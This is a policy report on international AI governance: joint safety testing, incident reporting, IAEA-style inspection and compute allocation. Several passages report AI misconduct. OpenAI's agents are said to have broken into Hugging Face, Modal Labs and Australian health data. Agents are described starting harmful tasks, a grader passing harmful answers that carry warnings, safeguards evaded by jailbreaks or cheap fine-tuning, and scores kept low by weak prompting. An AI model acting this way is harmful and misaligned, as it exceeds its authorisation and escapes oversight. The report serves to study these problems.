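| July 2025 | Nine members, led by Singapore and Britain | Four unnamed models | Act as agents: handle private data and possible fraud in nine languages, and solve hacking puzzles |

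In the 2024 pilot, three institutes tested Llama on mathematics problems to find out whether they would agree on its score, though they knew the problems were too easy for it. SG AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the account from Singapore's institute, reports an initial gap of more than five percentage points. The teams exchanged code and transcripts and traced the gap to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before the software cut it off. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American 96.4 and the British 94.8.

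The teams could not resolve their other disagreement by fixing bugs. On the reading test, which included questions with no answer, the Americans scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The Americans had told the model to reason step by step and had spent time improving their instructions, while the other two teams had kept theirs basic. All three scores are valid. A company that wants to know how a model handles ordinary instructions might prefer the British score. But an official who has to enforce a limit on dangerous capabilities needs the American approach, because otherwise a developer could stay under the limit by prompting its model badly.

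*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test, in which people and an AI grader both judged two models' responses to more than 6,000 newly translated prompts and their English originals. The human annotators found 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model into breaking its rules.

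The AI grader disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. When they disagreed, the model had usually opened with a warning and then given the harmful information, and the grader had passed the response because of the warning. For example, one model was asked whether somebody could run a DNA test on a lock of a named man's hair. It explained what the test would require and suggested talking to a lawyer. The AI grader passed this response, but the human annotator failed it.

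What counted as harm sometimes differed between the annotators' countries. The Canadian team, which graded the Cantonese responses, noticed that a prompt about infringing the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for infringement in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016. Testers can avoid most such problems by keeping to subjects on which countries' laws hardly differ, such as help with making a biological weapon.

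### Why a safe score can mislead

In its third test, the network moved from chatbots to agents. The American institute was not among the nine participants, although the hacking tests used software it had written. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran those tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025).

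*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger of the two agents in the fraud and privacy tests passed an average of 46 per cent of its tasks, and the smaller one 23 per cent. These pass rates reflect both safety and competence, because an agent failed if it carried out a malicious request, refused a harmless one or could not get its tools to work. In English, agents failed about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. With 156 tasks per language, a pass rate of 46 per cent also has a margin of error of about eight points either way.

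An agent can even seem safe because it is incompetent. The smaller agent scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on handling sensitive information. When the Canadian team read the transcripts, they found that agents working in Farsi often started harmful tasks but failed to finish them because they couldn't operate the tools. The team expected these agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A government that had seen only the score would have concluded that the smaller agent was safer in Farsi.

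In one set of puzzles from the hacking tests, a keyword search found signs of faults in the test computers, such as missing files, in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. A better model might have worked round the faults, but some of these failures may have been due more to the testers' equipment than to the model's lack of skill. An inspector who relied on such a test to certify that a model could not hack might therefore be wrong.

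Joint testing is useful because it reveals problems like these before anything depends on the results. An international body can do it credibly because the work needs little consent and mistakes are easy to correct. But it has been slow. The network took 20 months to complete its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026). The document covers automated tests that use ready-made questions, and its advice includes checking a sample of automated grades against human judgement. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions cover almost all of the behaviour that worried the UN Scientific Panel after the Hugging Face breach.

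The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They must also decide how much to publish, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* leaves open. Other testers need the details of an evaluation to repeat it, but explaining in detail how testers got a model to design a pathogen would help people who want to make one. Canada's institute has since argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous datasets and jailbreak methods.

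### How air crash investigators share what they find

Incident reports can reveal faults that testers didn't think to look for. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) cites an OECD count in which recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024. The OECD compiles its count from news stories, so part of the rise reflects growing press interest in AI, and incidents that companies keep to themselves don't appear.

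Aviation has a much better system. Under Annex 13 to ICAO's founding convention, the country where an aircraft crashes has to investigate. It must notify, with minimum delay, the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the country where the airline is based. For larger aircraft it must also notify ICAO. Each of those countries may send a representative, who can examine the wreckage and the flight recorders. A preliminary report is due within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

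The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents. Investigators leave blame and liability to the courts, so pilots and engineers have less reason to stay silent. The aviation industry also collects reports of near misses. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty.

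Governments can still obstruct an investigation. Iran shot down a Ukrainian airliner in January 2020, killing 176 people, and denied it for three days. The flight recorders reached a French laboratory that could read them six months later, in July. But Iran could not hide the crash itself, and satellite data and videos soon contradicted its account. A government could more easily hide an AI agent's break-in to a database, because it leaves no physical wreckage.

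Prompt reporting also does not guarantee prompt action. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people. Indonesian investigators published a preliminary report within the 30 days, describing a faulty sensor and repeated automatic commands that pushed the nose down. Airlines kept flying the model, and in March 2019 another one crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. China grounded the model the next day, and the United States, whose regulator had certified it, did so two days later.

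### How governments report outbreaks

The WHO's International Health Regulations deal with a problem closer to AI's, because an outbreak may have crossed a border before anybody understands it. Nearly every country is a party. Each has a national contact point that officials can reach at any hour. Once local reports of an urgent event come in, the government has 48 hours to assess it by asking four questions:

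- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO within 24 hours. It must always report a few diseases, including smallpox and new types of human influenza. The WHO may also act on unofficial sources, such as a news story or a doctor's message. It then asks the government to confirm the report, and the government must give a first reply within 24 hours.

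Governments adopted the present version of these rules in 2005, in response to a delay in reporting SARS, which killed 774 people. The disease, then unknown, appeared in southern China in November 2002, and China reported the outbreak to the WHO in February 2003. The rules at the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report it sooner. The present version also covers unknown diseases.

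The new rules did not prevent delay in the next large case. On 31 December 2019 WHO staff found a notice about a cluster of pneumonia on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked China for confirmation the following day and received a reply on 3 January, outside the 24-hour limit. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genome in the first days of January, but it did not become public until the 11th. The WHO cannot fine a government for reporting late or send investigators in without its permission.

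Governments also have a reason to delay reporting. South Africa reported the omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, soon after its scientists had identified it. Within days, dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. A health minister who remembers those bans may wait for another laboratory result before notifying the World Health Organization.

### What an AI version would need

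Borrowing from both systems, an international scheme for AI incidents would need at least the following:

- A trigger that an official can apply in an hour. Four questions might do here too: did the system act outside what its operator had authorised, did it affect people or computers in another country, could the same fault exist elsewhere, and is the system still running?
- A duty on companies to tell their own government, since a government cannot pass on what it doesn't know. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The EU's code of practice sets limits of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm.
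- A short first notice, with the analysis to follow. Investigators rarely know the cause on the first day, and other governments can disconnect a system without knowing it.
- Preserved evidence. The closest thing to a flight recorder is a complete log of what the agent did, together with a copy of the exact version of the model.
- A confidential route for near misses, and permission for the international body to ask questions on the basis of unofficial reports.

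The rules should also establish who investigates. When OpenAI's agent got into Australia's health statistics, the harm was in Australia but the evidence was in the United States. Under a rule like aviation's, Australia would lead the investigation, and the United States, as the country of design, would take part and obtain the logs from the company. Countries without an AI industry would then have a right to information they otherwise have to request as a favour.

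Much of this could work without American support for global governance, because an incident notice does not prescribe regulation. The United States and China have already made a narrow agreement on AI incidents. But UN members dropped even voluntary incident sharing from the purposes of the Global Dialogue, so the idea has more opponents than one might expect. The omicron case suggests that governments could win some of them over by agreeing in advance not to ban a country's AI products merely because it reported a fault promptly.

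### How the IAEA counts plutonium

A reporting system depends on governments and companies being honest. For more than sixty years, the IAEA has checked whether governments are honest about their nuclear material, and most proposals for AI inspectors borrow from it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) obliges its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA "safeguards" on all their nuclear material. Each state first declares its material, gives the IAEA the designs of its nuclear plants and keeps accounts of everything that enters or leaves them.

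Inspectors then check the accounts much as an auditor checks a warehouse. For each plant and period they calculate the "material unaccounted for":

unaccounted = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 120 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships 50 kg. It should have 130 kg left. If inspectors measure 127 kg, 3 kg are unaccounted for. The IAEA measures losses against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb, which it sets at 8 kg for plutonium. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect a loss of that size within about a month.

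Measurement always involves some error. A large plant that processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be off by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nothing had been stolen. IAEA inspectors therefore also put seals on containers, install cameras that run between their visits, and take samples for analysis in outside laboratories.

Checking a state's accounts also does not uncover plants that it never declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a large secret weapons programme while the IAEA was regularly visiting its declared sites. Some of the secret work took place only a few buildings away from those visits. Governments responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, and must let inspectors into other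 places at short notice, often 24 hours. Acceptance is voluntary, and more than 140 states have accepted it.

### Verification is not enforcement

Verification means checking whether a party is doing what it agreed to do, and enforcement means imposing a cost if it isn't. The IAEA verifies but does very little enforcement. If inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who takes it to the 35-state Board of Governors. The Board can demand that the state remedy the breach and can cut off the agency's technical assistance. It also reports the breach to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them.

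North Korea's case shows that inspectors can detect a violation years before any sanctions follow. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, on a single occasion. Within a year, IAEA chemists had analysed samples from the plant and concluded that it had separated plutonium several times. When the agency asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in April 1993 the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council. The Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the Council imposed sanctions only after the country tested a bomb in 2006.

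The IAEA repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits in its 2015 agreement with six world powers, but in May 2018 the United States left the agreement and restored its sanctions. Good verification makes it harder for governments to say they didn't know whether a state was complying, but they can still let a violation go unpunished or punish a state that has complied.

AI proposals often combine inspection with enforcement, which makes them look less realistic than they need to. Governments might let an agency inspect data centres long before they would let it shut one down.

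### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

In 2023, Sam Altman and others at OpenAI called for something like an IAEA for advanced AI. The comparison has since become a small field of research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history.

The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield sets out one of the more detailed plans in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). It begins with national rules that would require companies to notify their government before a very large training run and, later, to get its approval. Auditors would receive anonymous reports on how the biggest data centres use their chips. They could also send a cryptographic puzzle to chips chosen at random. A chip that fails to solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared training run, but the auditor would learn only that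 the chip is busy, not what it is computing.

An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. It would grow out of the network of safety institutes, and its last step would be to pilot inspections of data centres. Belfield leaves enforcement to a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", whose members would refuse to sell the most advanced chips to any country without a certified system.

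Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants a similar institution for a different reason. Gomes (2026) worries in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that if rich countries restrict access to downloadable models, poorer countries will turn to channels that nobody oversees. He would keep the models available and build the safeguards into hardware, with chips that can prove what kind of work they have done and a multilateral body to oversee them.

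### Can inspectors count AI?

Critics object that AI is much harder to count than plutonium, since a model is a file that somebody can copy in minutes. Belfield replies that inspectors would count chips. Training a frontier model takes huge, visible data centres. Many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has six to 59 manufacturers.

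Gomes describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's advanced chips in about seven months before American prosecutors broke it up. At roughly $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they would need about 18 months to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold that Belfield treats as the standard for extra scrutiny. A government with ten times as many chips could reach it in under two months. So inspectors could tolerate some missing chips, as the IAEA tolerates some measurement error, but they would need a fairly complete register.

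Counting plutonium has one large advantage over counting computing power, because the amount needed for a bomb stays about the same. The computing needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, so an AI agency would have to keep lowering its significant quantity. Belfield accepts that his scheme would be much less attractive if developers found far more efficient algorithms or learned to spread training across many small sites.

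Counting chips also doesn't show what people do with a finished model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. An inspector could not detect so little training from a data centre's electricity use. He proposes combining hardware checks with tests before release and legal liability, which is sensible, but most of those measures are work for national authorities. An international inspectorate could plausibly verify a limit on large training runs, but not whether people are misusing a model that is already on a million laptops.

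### Secrets, speed and the missing treaty

Companies fear that inspectors would pass their secrets to competitors or foreign intelligence services. The IAEA has handled a similar problem at uranium enrichment plants, where centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and dangerous. Inspectors follow agreed routes, and operators may cover sensitive equipment. Inspectors would learn even less from Belfield's cryptographic puzzles.

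That reply works for measuring how much computing somebody is doing, but less well for judging whether a model is safe, which requires examining the model itself. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing help with more complex technologies required much more trust because each side risked exposing sensitive information. This is another reason to leave testing models to national institutes.

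Diplomacy is also slow, and Belfield himself expects the institutions he proposes to take years or decades to build. Supporters reply that a shock can speed things up, as when governments seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear activity under an international authority between 1944 and 1951. But that plan, which the United States presented to the UN as the Baruch Plan, failed. Hatz cites research concluding that the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

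The most basic objection is that there is no treaty for an AI agency to verify. The IAEA's history partly answers this, because the agency existed for 11 years before the NPT and was already inspecting particular reactors and materials that governments had placed under safeguards in individual agreements. An AI agency could start in the same way, perhaps with a few data centres that two governments had chosen together, but it would still need a written agreement identifying them.

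Safeguards under the NPT apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at facilities they volunteer. An AI agency could not begin with the weaker states, because the training runs that matter most take place in the United States and China, and this makes the missing treaty a bigger problem. Large powers have let each other's inspectors in before. Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union stationed inspectors outside each other's missile factories for 13 years, but they had first agreed on the types of missile, the sites and the number of visits each side could make.

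Inspection is credible only after states have agreed what is to be inspected. Until then, an inspector has no declaration to check and no basis for saying that anyone has broken a promise. If governments founded an inspection agency before reaching that agreement, it would probably spend its early years arguing about access. Technical work on inspection methods can begin before states agree, and many people inside the AI companies want it to start.

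### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter about this work. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the signatories included senior executives. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), lists 1,386 names. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, in which its agents also broke into at least one other company, Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

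The signatories write that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They argue that society might need time to catch up, but that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They ask the US government to support joint work with other countries on "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask for a pause or an inspectorate.

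OpenAI endorsed the request as a company, in a statement quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (thezvi). In September the head of Anthropic went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models now. The public seems receptive. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said AI was developing too fast.

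Which tools to build depends on what governments want to limit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are developed. If governments used large training runs as a proxy for capability, a register of chips and Belfield's puzzles would provide much of the verification needed. But the letter's main concern is automated AI research, and the puzzles show only whether a chip is busy, not whether an agent running on it is designing the next model or answering customers' emails. To verify a limit on automated research, inspectors would need records of what a company's agents do, which are among its most closely guarded information.

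Lifland and colleagues suggest that it may be best to start with American rules and extend them abroad later. That would suit the letter's request, because the US government could pay for the tools and test them in American data centres without admitting foreign inspectors. Other governments could then see what they would be agreeing to.

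## Allocating computing power

A register of chips would show governments where the world's AI computing power is. Some proposals go further and would have an international body decide who may use that power, or how much of it. New deliveries are adding to the American lead that the UN Scientific Panel described. The research group Epoch AI can track the chip trade through customs records because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through packaging plants in Taiwan. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026, *The Epoch Brief*) report that 72 per cent of the computing power delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. The American share reached 78 per cent in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). By Epoch AI's estimate, five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

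People use the word "allocate" for three different decisions about this computing power:

- A training cap sets the largest amount of compute that anyone may use to train a model.
- A chip quota decides which countries or companies receive chips, and how many.
- A shared pool gives researchers time on machines that governments or donors have set aside for them.

A government could sensibly support one of these and oppose the other two, so it helps to take them separately.

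### A limit on training runs

The case for a cap on computing power starts from the complaint in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter that no company or country wants to slow down alone. If everyone has to stop at the same limit, nobody falls behind by stopping, and safety researchers get time to catch up. A uniform limit also means that nobody has to judge who deserves computing power.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, published a detailed version in November 2025. Its draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would also have to submit any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s (Nvidia's leading chip of 2023) to monitoring. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would need about five years to reach the cap, so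 anyone cheating with unmonitored hardware would have to wait years or link many small clusters. Other proposals would exempt one secure international laboratory, where frontier research could continue.

Great powers have capped strategic goods before. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and Japan 315,000, and all three scrapped ships to comply. The limits lasted until the end of 1936, when Japan left the treaty, having come to resent its smaller allowance. The governments negotiated the limits themselves, and no international organisation had a role in setting them.

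A uniform cap would avoid a quarrel over ratios, but it would not affect everybody equally. Companies that had already trained models above the limit would keep them unless the treaty required otherwise. A country that had never trained such a model might see the cap as a way of keeping it behind, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan.

Under such a treaty, an international body could usefully maintain the method for counting operations, propose a lower threshold when training becomes more efficient, and check compliance through inspections like those of the IAEA. The parties would still set the threshold. This makes a cap more like a speed limit than a ration, so the objection to international allocation barely applies to it. However, the two governments that matter most have not consented to a cap. Exemptions would also bring back the harder question of allocation, because somebody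 would have to decide who could exceed the limit, for instance to train a medical model.

### Who receives the chips

The US government already decides which countries may buy American AI chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could buy the chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Most of the roughly 120 countries in between were limited to about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, with exceptions for trusted companies. The rule put Poland and Switzerland, which had expected to count as allies, in this middle group.

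The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most companies had to comply. That December, the president announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved customers in China if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. China gets about 18 per cent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 per cent of the computing power. 何 attributes the gap to weaker chips and export controls, and concludes that decisions in Washington directly affect how AI capacity is spread around the world.

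These reversals are the best argument for giving the job to an international body. A country that wants to build a data centre needs to know what chips it will be able to buy in three years, and one foreign government can change that at short notice. An international allocator would have to publish its rule, hear appeals and give buyers a vote. It could also make access to chips conditional on safety, the kind of reward Ho and colleagues had in mind.

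Centre for Future Generations' *Enhancing global AI governance* proposes a gradual approach to allocating compute. With help from the G7, governments would first found an institution, open to all countries, that records who controls compute and who has access to it. This could prepare the way for a later organisation that manages access, to keep malicious or careless developers from getting enough compute to do serious damage.

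Keeping records is feasible, and governments that want to verify a cap would need the records anyway. Managing access is much harder because the organisation would own no chips. Companies design, make and buy them, so their home governments would have to force every transaction to follow the organisation's decisions.

An international body that allocated chips would also lack information that their owners have. To send chips to whoever would make the best use of them, it would need to know how busy each company's present chips are, what the company plans to train and how much it could achieve with more. Companies keep this secret, and every applicant has a reason to exaggerate its needs. A market limits exaggeration fairly well, since a company that orders twice what it needs has to pay for it. But a hospital in Malawi will always lose an auction to an advertising company. That is a good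 reason to help the hospital, which can be done without rationing the advertiser's chips.

Governments also find it hard to enforce the quotas they have. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* interprets the gap as a sign of smuggling. Trade statistics can disagree for innocent reasons, but smugglers have certainly evaded American controls, even though the United States has its own customs officers and prosecutors. An international allocator would have to rely on its members' officers and prosecutors, including those of members that wanted more chips than their quota.

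Governments increasingly treat chips as strategic goods, so each quota would become a bargain between blocs. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead. The United States leads a technology grouping called Pax Silica, and China offers help to developing countries through WAICO. Members of either bloc would probably use seats on an allocation board to supply friendly countries, and small countries' quotas might depend on their votes on other issues.

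### A pool for people who cannot buy

In 2024 the UN AI Advisory Body noted that developing countries hosted none of the world's 100 largest computing clusters capable of training big AI models. It proposed a Global Fund for AI to "put a floor under the AI divide". The fund would have an independent governing structure and would collect money and in-kind contributions to give developers in poorer countries shared computing power for training and adapting models. It would also pay for datasets, testing tools and a library of models. However, the Advisory Body called it unrealistic to guarantee access to computing power that the richest countries and companies struggle to get.

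Two years later the fund was still a proposal. In the Global Digital Compact, governments asked the Secretary-General to develop voluntary ways of paying for AI capacity (United Nations, *Objective 5.9*). He responded with a report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (United Nations, 2025), which aims for every country to reach a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" (Digital Watch, *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*). In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres set a target of $3 billion. In Shanghai that July, he said he would soon present recommendations (Global Issues, *Guterres*, 2026). In November, allAfrica still described the fund as something he had proposed.

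Participants at Bridgetown made a more specific proposal for regional pools. Governments, businesses and philanthropies would together give countries a basic level of computing power through shared graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, Xinhua reported. Pooling by region makes sense because a small country may not have enough work to keep a cluster busy all year, or enough engineers to maintain it, but ten neighbours could share a building, an electricity contract and a team.

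One model for sharing computing power is a US pilot scheme that gives researchers outside the large technology companies access to data and computing. *Should the UN govern global AI?* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2024) suggested expanding it internationally. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which interested countries combine machines and expertise. It also mentions Brazil's AI plan, which supports 100 research projects with Latin American and African partners.

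All of these pools would be tiny compared with the commercial fleet. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest data centres, including some still under construction, have the capacity of about 12 million H100s, roughly 27 per cent of the world's AI compute. The world total would then be about 44 million H100s, and a pool of 10,000 would be about 0.02 per cent of it. If the fund raised its $3 billion and spent it all on chips at $30,000 each, it could buy 100,000, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff.

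A pool of 10,000 chips would be too small to train frontier models for poorer countries. It would need about four years to perform the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates it took to train xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. Adapting an existing model to a new language, or testing whether it is safe in that language, takes far less computing power. In November the UN Scientific Panel stressed the value of such tests in a brief on AI capacity.

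A richer group of countries could try to build frontier models together. *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) argues that European and other "bridge powers" could probably combine enough existing and planned compute to do this within a few years, though they would need to invest much more to keep up afterwards. But this would be a joint industrial project, and its members would have little reason to share it with countries that had not paid.

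McNeil objects that a fund for poorer countries might deepen the dependence it is meant to reduce. If Microsoft or Amazon contributes computing time, the recipients build their work on software from a company that can end the gift. He adds that even a country with its own data centre may run it on Nvidia chips and OpenAI models. The fund could reduce the risk by preferring cash to gifts in kind, signing contracts for several years and using more than one supplier. McNeil is right that it still wouldn't change who controls AI technology, but a researcher who needs 50 chips this year is better off having them, regardless of who made them.

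Chips are also useless without electricity, connections and people who can use them. At a UN-backed internet forum in 2025, Jason Slater of the UN's industrial development agency used the term "compute deserts" for areas with no connectivity, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *WS 462 Bridging the Compute Divide A Global Alliance for AI* (2025). Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* reports that the panel drew lessons from Gavi, the vaccine alliance, and wanted any compute scheme to invest in local skills too.

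### The five questions, and the problem of time

The answers differ so much between caps, quotas and pools that a single verdict on "allocating compute" would be misleading.

| Question | Training cap | Chip quota | Shared pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the body get the information? | Only with a register of large sites and access to them | Hardly, since owners guard their plans and have reasons to exaggerate | Yes, for its own machines |
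| Do those who must act consent? | Needs the few states that host very large training runs | Needs the governments of chip makers, sellers and buyers | Needs only donors and hosts |
| Can it decide in time? | If it reviews the threshold often | Unlikely while sales grow this fast | Yes, by inviting applications every few months |
| Can a mistake be undone? | States can change the limit, but cannot recall a model that has spread | Rarely, once chips are in a buyer's data centre | Mostly, since time on a machine runs out |
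| Does it need value judgements? | Yes, on how much risk to accept | Yes, on whose economy and army should grow | Yes, on which research to help |

On timing, the problem is easy to quantify. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, as You shows in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. The General Assembly founded the Global Dialogue on 26 August 2025, and the second session opens on 3 May 2027, a little over 20 months later. That is about 2.25 doubling periods:

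growth = 2^(20.2 ÷ 9) ≈ 4.7

If the trend holds, quarterly sales will have grown nearly fivefold between the resolution that created a yearly meeting and the second meeting. Epoch AI sees some signs that growth is slowing, but they are not statistically significant. Even if sales only doubled each year, they would more than triple over that period.

An allocator could cope better by setting quotas as percentages of sales instead of numbers of chips. The American ceiling of 50,000 chips was a large allowance for most countries in January 2025, but by the end of 2027 it would have been a much smaller part of the market. A quota of 1 per cent of world sales would grow with the market. But the allocator would need to know world sales every quarter and watch for sellers who shipped their newest chips to favoured customers and filled everybody else's quotas with old ones.

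A shared pool's machines also become outdated, but the problem is milder because they can be replaced without renegotiating how computing power is divided worldwide.

### Ten thousand chips and three countries

The difficulty in the last row of the table would remain even with more information and faster decisions. Suppose a body has 10,000 GPUs to divide among three countries. The smallest has 1 million people and has submitted two strong research proposals, the middle one has 9 million and has submitted three, and the largest has 90 million and has submitted five.

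| Rule | Smallest country | Middle country | Largest country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 3,333 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| In proportion to population | 100 | 900 | 9,000 |
| In proportion to strong proposals | 2,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |

The smallest country gets 33 times as many GPUs under equal shares as under the population rule. All nine numbers are correct, but measuring the chips or the countries can't show which allocation is fair. Equal shares give every state the same amount, the population rule gives the same amount per person, and the proposals rule favours research that is ready to start.

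Technical facts can rule out some allocations. If a useful project needs at least 500 linked GPUs, then 100 would be of no use to the smallest country, so a rule that allocates GPUs by population would need a minimum. But that minimum doesn't determine whether the country should get 500, 2,000 or 3,333.

The proposals rule rewards countries for the researchers they already have. The largest country may have submitted only five strong proposals because it has few universities, and a pool should help with that sort of disadvantage. The rule looks the most scientific because experts can score the applications, but their scores are only scientific for similar projects. Experts can agree on which of two malaria projects is better, but they have no scientific way to rank either one against a project on flood warnings.

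A vote would not be neutral either, because the choice of voting rule would largely determine who gets the GPUs. The smallest and the middle country each get the most from equal shares, so with one vote per country, equal shares would win by two to one, even though 90 per cent of the people live in the country that loses. If votes were weighted by population, the largest country would choose the population rule on its own.

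Several international bodies do allocate things, and all of them have had to choose a rule of this kind.

### Why countries follow the ITU's radio plan

The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, has the longest record. Its member states meet every three or four years to revise the Radio Regulations, a binding treaty that assigns each band of radio frequencies to one or more types of use, such as broadcasting, aviation or mobile phones. National governments then license companies to use the bands in their own countries, so the ITU never has to choose between two phone companies.

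The ITU's role in orbit is closer to real rationing. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator stays over the same point on the ground, which makes that orbit valuable. But satellites that use the same frequencies too close together disrupt each other's signals. Most of these positions are first come, first served. A government files its plans with the ITU and negotiates with governments that filed earlier and might suffer interference, and then the ITU records its position. The government loses its claim if it doesn't start using the position within seven years of filing.

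Such a rule suits countries that already have satellites. Developing countries feared that no positions would be left by the time they could afford a satellite, and in 1988 they won a plan that reserves at least one position for every country in certain bands. The queue also led to speculation. Around the same time, Tonga, a Pacific kingdom with no satellites, claimed 16 positions. It kept six after other operators protested, and leased them out. The ITU thus combines a queue with equal shares, a political compromise that engineering alone could not have produced.

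The ITU cannot fine a state that ignores the plan. States mostly comply because a government that put a satellite in the wrong place would risk disrupting its own signal as well as its neighbour's. Chips don't interfere with each other this way. A company in Texas can switch on another 100,000 chips without slowing any chip in Nairobi, though it may push up the price of new chips. An American company that ignored a world chip quota would therefore gain computing power and lose nothing, unless its own government punished it.

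### COVAX had a rule but not enough doses

Vaccines are a better comparison, because the producers and their governments controlled the supply. In 2020 the WHO, Gavi and a vaccine research fund called CEPI set up COVAX to buy Covid-19 vaccines for the world. Under its rule, countries would receive doses in proportion to population until each had enough for 20 per cent of its people, after which the countries in greatest need would get more.

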